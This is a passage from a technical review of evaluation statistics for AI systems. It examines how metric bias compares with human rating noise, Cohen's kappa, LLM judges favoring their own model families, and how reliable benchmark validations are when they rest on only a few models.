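Shimorina concludes that the choice of level strongly affects the result, and recommends the sentence level because it better supports error analysis. But most of the difference in significance comes from the number of data points. With nine systems, a coefficient must reach about 0.7 to be significant, and higher after correcting for multiple tests, so the eight non-significant system-level correlations do not show that the metrics rank systems badly. The sentence-level results are not evidence of good ranking either, because the inputs contained one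 to five facts, and if longer inputs were harder for every system, this shared difficulty may have raised all nine correlations.

### When a biased metric beats a few human ratings

Human ratings are noisy but have no system bias if the raters measure the right thing, whereas metrics are biased but have little noise after averaging. Wei and Jia compared these two errors on translations into English from WMT's 2016 to 2019 campaigns (261 systems and 1,324 pairs) and on 17 summarization systems.

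They redrew the data 10,000 times and counted how often a metric and the human ratings disagreed about which of two systems was better. They divided this error into three parts: noise in the human ratings, variation in the metric due to a limited test set, and bias. A metric is biased on a pair if it would pick the wrong system even with unlimited outputs and noise-free human scores.

| Metric | Task | Pairs misordered | Due to bias |
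|---|---|---|---|
| BERTScore | Translation | 10.2% | 8.6% |
| chrF | Translation | 12.4% | 10.5% |
| BLEU | Translation | 14.1% | 12.7% |
| TER | Translation | 18.4% | 17.3% |
| ROUGE | Summarization | 29.6% | 29.4% |
| BERTScore | Summarization | 33.0% | 33.8% |

The last bias figure can exceed the total because random variation sometimes flips a wrong answer into a right one. Bias accounts for most of every metric's error, so larger test sets would hardly help. However, the redraws use the order in the full human data as the truth, so where that order is wrong, the error counts as the metric's bias.

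BERTScore ordered translation systems as accurately as human evaluation with 600 ratings per system, and more accurately than human evaluation with fewer ratings. According to Wei and Jia, small differences in quality also favor metrics. Even if an annotator gave every sentence its exact expected score, detecting a one-point difference on WMT's 100-point scale would take at least 10,000 ratings. The five best Chinese–English systems of 2019 were less than three points apart.

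The variance model explains the break-even point. An average of *m* ratings has error variance $\sigma_e^2/m$, and a metric with unlimited items has error variance $\sigma_b^2$, so the two are equally accurate when

$$m=\frac{\sigma_e^2}{\sigma_b^2}.$$

The biased proxy in the earlier table breaks even at nine ratings per system, so BERTScore's break-even point of 600 implies a much smaller bias relative to the noise. Wei and Jia found that BERTScore also matched 300 ratings from their imaginary perfect annotator. That annotator's scores had a standard deviation of about 19 points in 2019, which implies that BERTScore has a bias of about one point per system (19/√300). (Wei and Jia label the 19 a variance, but their sample sizes only fit a standard deviation.) A one-point bias matters when all the systems are within three points of each other.

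BERTScore scores differed significantly in over half of the pairs where the human ratings did not. This is an advantage only when the metric is right. The comparison also assumes that WMT's raters, a mix of crowdworkers and researchers, were unbiased. Wei and Jia acknowledge that professional linguists may rank systems differently, as may raters who are asked, for example, about grammar instead of meaning.

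### One score with two meanings

von Däniken, Deriu and Cieliebak (2024), in *A Measure of the System Dependence of Automated Metrics*, tested whether a metric treats all systems alike. They used 15 Chinese-to-English systems from WMT's 2023 campaign and XCOMET, the metric that had correlated best with human ratings that year. Experts had marked the errors in 1,177 segments per system and subtracted points by severity, so 0 is a perfect score.

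For each system, the researchers fitted a curve that predicts the expert score from the XCOMET score. An XCOMET score of 0.7 corresponded to an average expert score of −5.2 for Lan-BridgeMT, the system that the experts ranked first, and −10.2 for NLLB-Greedy, which they ranked last. XCOMET's segment-level correlation of 0.65, which is high for a translation metric, didn't reveal this difference.

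The researchers then fitted one curve to all the systems together and used it to convert each system's XCOMET scores into expert points. The converted average was 0.8 points too low for Lan-BridgeMT and 2.0 points too high for NLLB-Greedy. The researchers measured system dependence as the range of these deviations, which was 2.8 points. The expert averages had a range of 4.5 points.

This is less serious than it seems, because in the variance model the same proxy score corresponds to different human quality for different systems even if the proxy has no system bias. When item noise is large, a high score on one output is mostly luck, and the best guess about its human score is still the system's average. A single curve fitted to all systems therefore underrates good systems and overrates bad ones, but the systems' averages can still be in the right order.

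Much of XCOMET's system dependence follows this harmless pattern. Its deviations correlate at −0.93 with the expert averages across the 15 systems. BLEU's range was 4.2 points, close to the 4.5 of a baseline that scores systems by their names plus random noise. A metric with almost no item-level information will have a range near the full spread of the expert averages, whether or not it ranks the systems well.

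To check that the deviations were not sampling error, von Däniken and colleagues randomly split individual systems' ratings into halves. On the Chinese–English data, the range of deviations was much smaller between these halves than between real systems. But two halves of one system have the same quality, so this check cannot distinguish the harmless pattern from a bias that changes rankings.

The ranking errors are better evidence of such a bias. XCOMET ranked NLLB-Greedy 12th instead of 15th, ahead of ONLINE-M, although the experts rated ONLINE-M 1.1 points higher, a quarter of the whole range. XCOMET misordered ten of the 105 pairs, and its Spearman correlation with the expert ranking was 0.94.

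### Raw agreement and Cohen's kappa

Studies of LLM judges often report item-level agreement as a percentage, which depends on how common each label is. Cohen's kappa (κ) corrects for the agreement expected by chance:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement that two unrelated raters would reach if they used each label as often as the judge and the humans do. Suppose a judge agrees with a human on 90% of pass-or-fail decisions. If each passes half of the outputs, κ is 0.80. If each passes 90% of them, chance alone gives 82% agreement, and κ is only 0.44.

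Correcting for chance can change how much human raters appear to agree, too. In *Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues, 2025), all three annotators gave the same score 81% of the time, but Krippendorff's α, another chance-corrected measure, averaged 0.28. Most of the answers were good, so raters had few opportunities to agree on low scores.

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, compared raw agreement with κ for 21 LLM judges on three benchmarks. On MT-Bench, a set of chatbot answers with human preferences, raw agreement ranged from 79% to 85% and κ from 0.38 to 0.51. Much of this gap probably comes from comparing different sets of items, because raw agreement leaves out the items that people called a tie and κ apparently includes them. Norman and colleagues instead attribute the gap to chance agreement, which they put at about one third because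 the possible labels are A, B and tie, but at that level 85% raw agreement would correspond to a κ of 0.78.

RewardBench gives a fairer comparison because it has only two labels. The average gap there was 10 percentage points. Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with the labels on 95.6% of items and had a κ of 0.90, while Qwen 3 8B agreed on 82.9% and had a κ of 0.62. Both κ values are close to what these agreement rates would give if chance agreement were one half.

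Kappa also penalizes errors that do not affect rankings. *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz et al., 2025) tested 54 judges on 1,994 responses to questions with known answers. Thirty-six judges had a Pearson correlation of at least 0.80 with the human scores, but only 27 of them also agreed with individual annotators about as well as the annotators agreed with one another (κ = 0.80). The paper describes a hypothetical judge that scores every response 0.3 points too low and has a correlation of 0.95 but a κ of 0.45. Such a judge would be excellent for ranking systems, though a poor choice for deciding whether a response is acceptable.

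A preference for the first or second answer can be equally harmless for rankings. In Norman and colleagues' tests, Qwen 3 8B gave nearly the same verdicts on repeated comparisons, yet favored one position about 69% of the time. Running every comparison in both orders cancels that preference in the averages, though it produces more ties and does not cancel a preference for one of the systems.

### Judges that favor particular systems

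Gera, Boni and colleagues (2024) argue in *JuStRank* that the usual tests of LLM judges miss this problem because they ignore which system produced each response. The most familiar example is self-preference. Arena (2026), the company behind Chatbot Arena, found that LLM judges prefer their own responses 70% more often than human voters prefer them.

However, a judge may prefer its own answers because they are better. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, point out that earlier studies had trouble separating this explanation from bias because they mostly used subjective tasks.

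*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a bias estimate can depend on the way it is calculated. Models from four open-weight families (Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi) judged one another's answers to 194 prompts, with the answers shown in both orders. No judge saw its own answers, because another model represented its family. When bias was measured by comparing a judge's support for its own family with its support for the others, Qwen looked strongly biased (+0.160) and Yi did not (−0.004). But this measure had a correlation of 0.95 with the quality of the families' answers, so Qwen looked biased mainly because its answers were good.

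The better comparison keeps the answers fixed and changes the judge. Qwen's answers received 62.0% support from the Qwen judge and 54.4% from the other three judges, a difference of 7.6 percentage points, which was also the difference for Yi. The difference was positive for all four families, ranging from 3.4 to 8.4 points and averaging 6.7. That average is larger than eight of the nine gaps between adjacent models in the top ten of one AlpacaEval leaderboard.

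Familiarity may partly explain the family effect. The judges assigned about twice the probability per token to text from their own model family, and controlling for this reduced the estimated effect by 61%, though Awuni and colleagues caution that the reduction does not prove causation. The judges were also old, unstable models that reversed 55% of their verdicts when the answers swapped places.

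Spiliopoulou and colleagues controlled for quality with human ratings, modeling a judge's score as a function of the human score, the judge's general leniency, and any extra credit or penalty it gave to outputs from itself or its model family. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favored their own outputs, while Llama 3 8B scored its own lower than the human ratings justified. The effects were small, but the judges' average scores also fell in a narrow range, mostly between 0.90 and 1.0. A gap of 0.02 between GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet would be about as large as the bias. Noise in the human scores could inflate these estimates, because the regression then corrects too little for real differences in quality. The main results held when the researchers replaced the human scores with scores from other companies' models.

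#### From favoritism to a wrong ranking

*Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (Han and Kim, 2026) measured item-level agreement, system rankings and favoritism on the same data. Five judges reevaluated 4,000 Chatbot Arena comparisons among nine systems, and each comparison had one human vote. The table gives each judge's agreement with the voters and how much more it favored its own company's systems than other companies', relative to the human votes.

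| Judge | κ, single outputs | Kendall's τ, systems | System pairs misordered (of 36) | Extra support for own company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.30 | 0.89 | 2 | +0.19 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.27 | 0.89 | 2 | −0.14 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.22 | 0.67 | 6 | +0.13 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.20 | 0.67 | 6 | +0.17 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.05 | 0.17 | 15 | −0.04 |

The Haiku and Opus judges had similar κ values, but Opus misordered three times as many pairs of systems. The voters ranked the older model Claude Opus 4 seventh of nine, while the Opus and Sonnet judges ranked it fourth. But a judge's developer does not predict its bias well. Haiku disfavored systems from Anthropic, its own developer, while Luna, an OpenAI model, favored them by 0.245.

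More verdicts did not fix the biased rankings. Han and Kim took the 23 pairs of systems with a clear winner among voters and resampled up to 100 verdicts per pair. Haiku and Flash-Lite reliably picked the voters' winner on 22 of the 23 pairs with only 25 verdicts, while human votes needed at least 50 on eight of the pairs. Even with 100 verdicts, Sonnet did not reliably pick the voters' winner on six pairs, Opus on eight and Luna on 16. This matches the variance model, in which a judge with little bias needs fewer verdicts than human voters do, but extra verdicts don't correct a large bias.

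With only nine systems, the rankings alone can't establish bias, because every judge's τ was within the range that random errors on single comparisons could have produced. The evidence for bias comes from the favoritism figures and the pairs that never settled. Luna ran with its reasoning turned off, which may explain its poor results. The voters are also not an authority on correctness, and Han and Kim suggest that the larger Claude models may give more weight to accuracy than to presentation.

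A judge can treat systems unequally even when it shares no model family with them. In search evaluation, *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) reports that LLM judges placed all the LLM-based rankers above "oracle" rankers, which draw on the human relevance labels. Those labels gave the reverse order, but they also give the oracles a built-in advantage, so judge bias may not explain all of the reversal.

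A judge can apply the same standard to every system and still rank the systems incorrectly. *LLMs Judging LLMs* (2025) proves that consistent judging is enough to recover the right ranking when there are two grades, but not when there are three or more. Suppose the possible grades are 0, 1 and 2, and a judge scores the worst and best answers correctly but gives an average of only 0.2 to answers that deserve 1. System A's answers all deserve 1. System B's answers deserve 2 in 40% of cases and 0 in the rest, for a true average of 0.8. The judge gives A an average of 0.2 and B an average of 0.8, which reverses their order.

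A second judge is the usual safeguard when there are no human labels. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), agreement was 76% between different judges and 86% between repeated runs of the same judge. In Han and Kim's data, requiring a second company's judge to confirm each result removed most of Luna's errors but left only eight of the 23 pairs with a conclusion. Requiring Haiku and Flash-Lite to confirm each other removed no errors, because they agreed on all 23 pairs, including the one that both got wrong.

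## Recent validations of benchmarks and LLM judges on few models

In 2024, developers promoted several chatbot benchmarks by how closely they reproduced the Chatbot Arena ranking. Length-controlled AlpacaEval corrected for a GPT-4 judge's preference for long answers, Arena-Hard took difficult prompts from Arena conversations, WildBench used requests from real users, and MixEval combined questions from existing benchmarks. The evidence in each case was the correlation between benchmark scores and Arena ratings across the models that had both.

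Later validations follow the same design. *Tuning LLM Judge Design Decisions for 1/1000 of the Cost* (Salinas, Swelam and Hutter, 2025) compared judges by their correlation with the Arena over 26 models. *JudgeArena* (Lushtaku, Kargi and colleagues, 2026), a software library for LLM-judge benchmarks, used 20 models. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) varied the anchor, the one model whose answers a judge compares with every other model's. *Correlating and Predicting Human Evaluations of Language Models* (Schaeffer, Koura and colleagues, 2025) checked ordinary benchmarks against human ratings of four models. Two benchmarks for research agents, *DR³-Eval* (Xie, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) and *ARE-bench* (Lin, Ren and colleagues, 2026), compared the rankings of different LLM judges.

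The table uses the interval that Lushtaku and colleagues reported and calculates the others with the small-sample formulas. If a study reports several coefficients, the interval is for the highest one.

| Validation | Models | Compared with | Coefficient | 95% interval | Claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Blind Men and the Elephant* | 4 | Human labels | Same order | None exists | "a reliable basis for our model comparisons" |
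| Schaeffer and colleagues | 4 | Human preferences | Mostly strongly positive | None given | Benchmarks are "surprisingly reliable predictors" |
| *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* | 5 | Human ratings | r_s 0.60 | −0.67 to 0.98 | Too few models for significance |
| *SHADOWBENCH* | 6 | Mathematicians | r_s 0.99 | 0.85 to 1.00 | "a coarse test" |
| Xie and colleagues | 6 | Other LLM judges | Mean r_s 0.92 | 0.26 to 0.99 | Rankings "almost identical" |
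| Lin and colleagues | 7 | Other LLM judges | r_s 0.93 to 0.96 | 0.67 to 1.00 | A new judge preserves the ranking |
| Han and Kim | 9 | Arena votes | τ 0.17 to 0.89 | 0.69 to 0.96 | A new judge changes the ranking |
| Lushtaku and colleagues | 20 | Arena votes | r_s 0.48 to 0.78 | 0.47 to 0.92 | Rank correlations are noisy |
| Don-Yehiya and colleagues | 22 | Arena ratings | τ 0.32 to 0.58 | 0.34 to 0.75 | The anchor matters about as much as the judge |
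| Salinas and colleagues | 26 | Arena ratings | r_s up to 0.90 | 0.76 to 0.96 | Item-level agreement separates judges better |

The interval for *SHADOWBENCH* is surprisingly narrow for six systems, but fragile. Without ties, a Spearman coefficient for six systems cannot fall between 0.943 and 1, so the 0.99 must involve a tie. If the tied systems had been ranked in the wrong order, the coefficient would have been 0.943 and the interval 0.38 to 1.00.

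A high correlation over more models can be strong evidence. *MAGAR*'s Pearson correlation of 0.985 over 16 models has a confidence interval from 0.96 to 0.99, if the averages are normally distributed and the models can be treated as independent. Even if the true correlation were 0.96, the proxy would misorder only about one pair of models in ten.

### Four models and 8,800 correlations

Schaeffer and colleagues studied the chat versions of Meta's Llama 2 with 7, 13, 34 and 70 billion parameters. Paid annotators compared each model's conversations with GPT-3.5's on a seven-point scale. The data cover 11,291 single-turn and 2,081 longer conversations, each rated by at least three of the 2,104 annotators. Averaging the ratings gave each model 55 human scores for different kinds of conversation. The researchers also ran 160 standard benchmarks on the four models. Pairing each benchmark with each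 human score gives 8,800 correlations, each calculated from four data points, one per model.

Most of the correlations were strongly positive. However, human scores for adversarial dishonesty, adversarial harmfulness and safety tended to fall as benchmark scores rose, and human scores for language assistance and open question answering were unrelated to most benchmarks.

Four models can be ordered in 24 ways. If all the scores were independent and untied, about 367 of the 8,800 pairs would match perfectly by chance. About 1,467 would have a Spearman coefficient of at least 0.8, and about as many would have one of −0.8 or below. A perfect match between one benchmark and one human score could therefore easily be due to chance. But chance does not explain the overall pattern, because independent scores would produce about as many strong negative correlations as positive ones.

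Model size explains the correlation between benchmark scores and human scores. The researchers chose four models from one family that differ mainly in their number of parameters, to keep other variation small. Larger models tend to do better on most benchmarks and to please people more, so the two kinds of score rise together. Anything else that grows with size would also correlate with the human scores. For example, the memory needed to load each model would have a Spearman correlation of 1 with every human score that rises at each step from the smallest model to the largest, but it would not help anyone choose between two 70-billion-parameter models. Results from four sizes of one model cannot show whether a benchmark would help with that choice, which is the more useful thing to know.

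The exceptions are hard to interpret for the same reason. If most benchmarks order the models by size, a human score unrelated to size still has a one-in-six chance of correlating with them at −0.8 or lower. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that more capable models may break safety rules more easily, or that safety benchmarks may be poor, but negative correlations in a few of 55 categories are weak evidence for either explanation.

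#### Three dimensions that had to be there

The paper also applies a singular value decomposition to the table of 8,800 Pearson correlations. This breaks the table into independent patterns and gives each one a strength. Only three patterns had a strength above zero, and the paper takes this as a sign of "three underlying dimensions" that connect benchmarks and human judgments.

Any data on four models would give at most three. To compute Pearson's *r*, subtract the mean from a benchmark's four scores and rescale them so that their squares add up to 1. Call the results $a_1,\dots,a_4$, and do the same to a human score to get $b_1,\dots,b_4$. Then

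$$r=a_1b_1+a_2b_2+a_3b_3+a_4b_4,\qquad \sum_k a_k=\sum_k b_k=0.$$

Four numbers that must add up to zero have only three degrees of freedom, so every benchmark and every human score is a point in the same three-dimensional space. Random numbers in the two tables would also produce three nonzero singular values. Spearman's coefficient applies the same formula to ranks and has the same limit.

Schaeffer and colleagues note that four models limit the rank of the table to four, but subtracting the mean lowers that limit to three. The strength of the first pattern is a real finding, since random numbers would not produce such a dominant one. They call it a "general ability" factor, but with these models it could equally be a model size factor.

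#### Predicting the fourth model

The researchers also predicted human scores from all the benchmarks together. They fitted a linear regression to three models, used it to predict the fourth model's human scores, and repeated this, leaving out each model in turn. The predictions were mostly close to the actual scores.

With far more benchmarks than models, many sets of weights fit the three models' human scores exactly. The usual choice, the set with the smallest weights, predicts the fourth model's score as a weighted combination of the other three models' human scores, and the benchmarks only determine how much each of the three counts. Suppose people rate all four models lower on coding than on casual advice. The other three models' scores would then predict the fourth's fairly well in each category, even if the benchmarks added no information. A prediction from the parameter count alone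 would be a better baseline than no prediction.

The paper's discussion is more careful than its abstract. It warns against over-interpreting the predictions because the sample is small and the analysis assumes linearity, draws no strong conclusions about individual benchmarks, and says that more chat models and more human data could greatly improve the predictions.

The human data are valuable for other purposes. At least 40,000 ratings can show how much people prefer the largest Llama 2 model to the smallest for a given kind of request, and whether that preference really reverses in the safety categories. They could also be used to test LLM judges on single conversations. The precision of these results depends on the number of ratings, which is large.

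### JudgeArena and the case for item-level agreement

Lushtaku and colleagues tested ten judges on English battles from Chatbot Arena, using 100 instructions for each of the 20 models with the most battles. They calculated Cohen's kappa between each judge and the human voters on single battles, and the Spearman correlation between the judge's ranking of the 20 models and the human ranking. They computed the intervals for kappa by resampling the instructions and those for the correlation by resampling the models. The table shows six of the ten judges.

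| Judge | Kappa, single battles | Spearman correlation, 20 models |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | 0.15 (0.12 to 0.18) | 0.69 (0.29 to 0.92) |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.14 (0.11 to 0.17) | 0.67 (0.28 to 0.87) |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.12 (0.09 to 0.15) | 0.75 (0.41 to 0.93) |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.13 (0.10 to 0.16) | 0.78 (0.47 to 0.92) |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.17 (0.14 to 0.20) | 0.72 (0.36 to 0.91) |
| Skywork-Critic-70B | 0.08 (0.05 to 0.11) | 0.48 (0.03 to 0.80) |

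Bonett and Wright's formula gives a confidence interval of 0.46 to 0.92 for DeepSeek-V3.2, almost the same as the bootstrap interval. With 20 models and coefficients well below 1, neither method has the problems that arise with five models and near-perfect agreement.

The correlations are lower than those AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard reported. Lushtaku and colleagues attribute this to their choice of models, which are stronger and much closer in quality. The range-restriction formula makes this explanation plausible. If the errors stay the same size, a correlation falls from 0.90 to 0.75 when the spread in quality shrinks to about 55% of its original size.

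They also find the Spearman correlations much noisier than kappa. Kappa rises with size across the three Qwen judges, while the smallest of them has the highest Spearman correlation. But the three kappa intervals overlap heavily, so kappa isn't decisive either. An interval for the difference between two judges would be narrower, because all the judges scored the same battles. Even the best kappa is low. When the researchers re-annotated 200 battles by hand, their own agreement with the voters was 0.2. The paper says the judges outperform this figure, but none of the judges in its English results does.

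#### The earlier measurement

Lushtaku and colleagues cite an earlier study by Salinas and colleagues on the noisiness of rank correlations. David Salinas is an author of both papers. The earlier study used Qwen2.5 models of six sizes as judges and evaluated each judge with two measures, using 6,500 comparisons for each measure. For the Spearman correlation, the judge compared 26 models with a baseline on 250 prompts each. For item-level agreement, it judged 6,500 battles that people had already voted on. The table gives the mean and standard deviation over random draws of prompts or battles.

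| Size of judge | Spearman correlation, 26 models | Agreement with voters |
|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 0.82 ± 0.066 | 0.42 ± 0.006 |
| 7 billion | 0.83 ± 0.082 | 0.45 ± 0.006 |
| 32 billion | 0.90 ± 0.052 | 0.48 ± 0.006 |
| 72 billion | 0.88 ± 0.074 | 0.50 ± 0.006 |

As judge size increases from 3 to 32 billion parameters, agreement rises by ten standard deviations, while the Spearman correlation rises by only slightly more than one. Only agreement distinguishes the two largest judges.

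Salinas and colleagues resampled the prompts but kept the same 26 models, so their ±0.052 leaves out the uncertainty from the choice of models. *JudgeArena* resampled the models and used the same prompts throughout. Each study therefore understates how much a rank correlation could change if both the prompts and the models were new.

In the earlier paper, judges with fewer than 7 billion parameters did no better on either measure than a rule that always prefers the longer answer. Although a correlation of 0.82 over 26 models is far above the threshold for significance, that rule would do about as well.

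Salinas and colleagues conclude that item-level agreement is better to optimize because it distinguishes judges at a much lower cost. That is right if the aim is a judge that agrees with people on single answers, but less safe for a leaderboard, since judges with similar kappas can rank systems very differently, as Han and Kim's did. Among the nine prompted judges in *JudgeArena*, kappa and the Spearman correlation are slightly negatively related (−0.28). Nine judges are too few to draw a conclusion from that, but the figures provide no evidence that a higher kappa brings a better ranking.

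*JudgeArena* also estimates Arena ratings by replacing the human voters with an LLM judge. With the default judge, the estimates were off by 54 points per model on average, which the paper calls a faithful approximation. A model rated 54 points above another wins about 58% of their battles. An error of that size is acceptable for placing a new model roughly on the scale, but it could easily reverse the order of two neighboring models at the top.

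### The best of many candidates

The intervals so far assume that the researchers tested only one proxy. In practice, they often try several prompts, judge models or benchmark mixtures and keep the one that correlates best with the human ranking. Every observed correlation is partly due to chance, and chance has usually raised the highest one, so the chosen proxy's correlation will tend to be lower on other models.

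Suppose that *k* candidates all have the same true correlation, which is $z$ on Fisher's scale, and that each estimate has standard error SE. The candidates score the same models, so their errors also have some correlation *c* with each other. The best one will then typically appear at about

$$z_{\text{best}}\approx z+E_k\cdot SE\cdot\sqrt{1-c},$$

where $E_k$ is the expected maximum of *k* standard normal draws, 1.54 for ten candidates and 2.43 for 80. The table converts the results back to Spearman correlations for candidates whose true correlation is 0.80.

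| Candidates tried | 20 models, *c* = 0 | 20 models, *c* = 0.8 | 8 models, *c* = 0 | 8 models, *c* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| 80 | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.98 | 0.93 |

Rewordings of one prompt probably resemble the columns with *c* = 0.8, while judges from different companies may be closer to independent. In the worst case for 20 models, the winner's correlation is 0.94. Its ordinary 95% interval, 0.83 to 0.98, excludes the true value of 0.80, and a reader who sees only the winner cannot tell.

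Salinas and colleagues ran a far larger search, covering 4,480 judge configurations. They combined 80 prompts with seven judge models, four temperature settings and the choice of whether to judge each pair in both orders. But they selected on item-level agreement, which has the advantage of low noise. With a standard deviation of 0.006, the best of 80 equally good prompts would appear only about 1.5 percentage points better than it is. They started all the configurations on a ninth of the battles, where the noise is larger, and kept the best third at each of two further stages with more data. They also report results on separate test data sets. They estimate that the search cost about $2,000 and that evaluating as many judges by the AlpacaEval or Arena-Hard method would have cost about $2 million.

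#### Anchors

Comparing every pair of models requires many judgments, so AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard compare each model with a single anchor. Don-Yehiya and colleagues tried each of 22 models as the anchor on the 750 prompts of Arena-Hard-v2.0. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, Kendall's τ between the resulting ranking and the Arena ranking ranged from 0.32 to 0.58 and averaged 0.48. The worst anchor was OpenAI's o3, the strongest model in the set, and the best was Qwen3 32B.

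Even without these correlations, there is good reason to avoid o3 as an anchor. It beat every other model on about 500 of the 750 prompts, and a prompt on which every model loses to the anchor gives little information about which of them is better. The same is true of prompts on which every model beats a very weak anchor. The paper finds the same pattern with four other judges and on AlpacaEval's prompts, so its advice to choose an anchor of middling strength is well supported.

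The case for Qwen3 32B in particular is much weaker. It was the best of 22 on one set of models, and the interval around its τ of 0.58 runs from 0.34 to 0.75. Someone who adopted it and quoted 0.58 as the benchmark's agreement with humans would probably overstate that agreement.

The paper's power analysis concerns the number of prompts. Detecting a true win rate of 55% takes 617 informative comparisons. Because some comparisons are uninformative, this requires about 1,000 to 1,400 prompts, more than Arena-Hard-v2.0 has. More prompts would make the ranking of the 22 models more reliable, but the sample for choosing an anchor would still be only 22 models.

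#### Mixtures and metrics

Benchmark mixtures allow the most extreme selection, because the developer can adjust continuous weights. If the weights can take any value, three benchmarks whose results differ enough can exactly reproduce any human scores for four models, and 19 such benchmarks can do the same for 20 models. The correlation on the models used for fitting is then 1, even if the benchmarks measure nothing relevant. Requiring positive weights or using only a few benchmarks reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it.

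Selection can also involve a choice between just two measures. *ARE-bench* reports the share of tasks on which a model meets every requirement as its headline result, along with a partial-credit score. When Lin and colleagues compared judges, the average rank correlation was 0.95 for partial credit and 0.90 for the headline measure. They reported both correlations but plotted the partial-credit rankings because that correlation was higher. The lower figure applies to the leaderboard.

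### Agreement between LLM judges

Human ratings of long research reports are expensive, and some papers validate an LLM judge by comparing its rankings with those of another LLM judge. Xie and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen-Max re-rank six models that GPT-5.1 had already scored. The mean Spearman correlation was 0.924, which four swaps of neighboring models across the three new rankings would produce. Xie and colleagues suspect that judges scored models from their own series too high.

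*ARE-bench* evaluated seven models, including some from DeepSeek, Qwen and GLM, the same three families that supplied its judges. On a subset of 20 tasks, all three judges ranked GPT-6.1-Sol first. When the judges' rankings were compared in pairs, two pairs differed by one swap of two neighboring models, and the third differed by the equivalent of two such swaps.

Such a comparison shows whether the result depends on the choice of judge. It says much less about whether people would agree, because judges can share a bias. Suppose two judges' scores for a system are

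$$x_1=s+c+b_1,\qquad x_2=s+c+b_2,$$

where *s* is quality as people see it, *c* is a bias common to both judges (a liking for long, tidy reports, say), and $b_1$ and $b_2$ are their separate biases. All four are unrelated to each other. If *s* and *c* have variance 1 and each separate bias has variance 0.1, then the correlation between the judges is 2/2.1 = 0.95, but each judge's correlation with human judgment is only $1/\sqrt{2.1}=0.69$. Without the common bias, two judges with a correlation of 0.95 would each have a correlation of $\sqrt{0.95}$, or about 0.98, with human judgment. The figure of 0.95 cannot distinguish an excellent pair of judges from a mediocre one, however many systems it covers.

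A common bias of some size is likely, given the shared mistakes that Kim and colleagues found among language models.

In the study of anchors, the single-anchor rankings had an average τ of 0.90 with the ranking that the same judge produced from all pairs of models, but only 0.48 with the human ranking. The judge was thus much more consistent with itself than with people, though some of the difference must come from the prompts, since Arena-Hard's are harder than the Arena's usual ones. The choice of reference ranking also affected which anchors looked good. Qwen3 235B was the second-best anchor by the human ranking and the third-worst by the judge's own.

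*Constantly Improving Image Models Need Constantly Improving Benchmarks* (Ge, Luo and colleagues, 2025) gives the most direct comparison of judges' agreement with humans and with each other. Three models judged eight image generators, and five people ranked all eight outputs for each of 200 prompts. Kendall's τ between the judges and the human consensus was 0.117 for GPT-4o, 0.083 for Gemini 2.0 and 0.045 for Qwen2.5-VL. The first two are statistically significant, which shows that even weak agreement can be significant when there are many outputs. Ignoring ties, a τ of 0.117 means that the judge misorders 44% of pairs. Pearson's *r* between the judges was 0.48 to 0.63.

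The gap is probably smaller than these figures suggest. Pearson's *r* and Kendall's τ are different scales, and an *r* of 0.6 corresponds to a τ of about 0.4 for normally distributed scores. Prompts that are hard for every generator can also raise the correlation between judges without helping them rank the generators. The researchers also broke ties in the judges' scores at random, which made the judges' agreement with people lower than it might have been. When they compared individual people and judges by τ alone, the judges had only slight positive correlations even with each other.

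These figures concern rankings of outputs for single prompts, so they do not measure how well the judges rank the eight generators overall. The human data could hardly be used to test that, because only 8 of the 28 pairs of generators differed significantly in the human rankings, and 7 of those 8 involved Anole, an early open model that did badly. Ge and colleagues used a majority vote of the three judges for their leaderboard and say that better judges may be needed.

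Besides comparing judges, Xie and colleagues had four experts review 50 reports, which tests the scores of individual reports. For *ARE-bench*, Lin and colleagues had each task's author check every requirement that the judge had marked as failed in a trial run. This check can find requirements that the judge wrongly failed, but not those it wrongly passed. The two newer judges disagreed on 715 of 9,874 requirements, and in 648 of those cases DeepSeek marked the requirement as failed and Qwen marked it as passed. One judge must be wrong in each case, and only human review can determine which. Lin and colleagues name independent human annotation as their next step.

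## Human re-checks after newer systems appeared

Only new human ratings can show whether a proxy still agrees with people about systems built after its validation. Researchers rarely collect them, since proxies are meant to avoid the need for human ratings. One of the few large re-checks concerns GenEval, a benchmark for models that generate images from text.

### GenEval at release

*GENEVAL* (Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt, 2023) contains 553 short prompts that ask for one or two objects, a number of objects, a color or a relative position. The scoring is automatic. An object detector finds and counts the objects in an image, and their outline coordinates show which one is above or to the left of the other. CLIP, a model that matches images with text, identifies the colors. An image passes only if every requested element is correct.

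For the human check, five annotators described each of 1,200 images, 400 from each of three systems. The systems were two image generators, Stable Diffusion 2.1 and IF-XL, and one that only retrieved existing images from a database. GenEval agreed with the annotators on 83% of images, while the annotators agreed with one another on 88%. On the 860 images where all five annotators agreed, GenEval agreed with them on 91%. CLIPScore, a simpler measure of how well an image fits its prompt, reached 80% overall after the researchers tuned its threshold for each task.

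Ghosh and colleagues also listed types of images that caused scoring errors, such as objects with holes, overlapping objects of the same type, and clip art. Three systems were too few to show whether these errors would affect some models more than others. GenEval still became a primary evaluation in many image-generation papers, which typically reported gains of 2 to 3 points over earlier models.

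### The 2025 re-check

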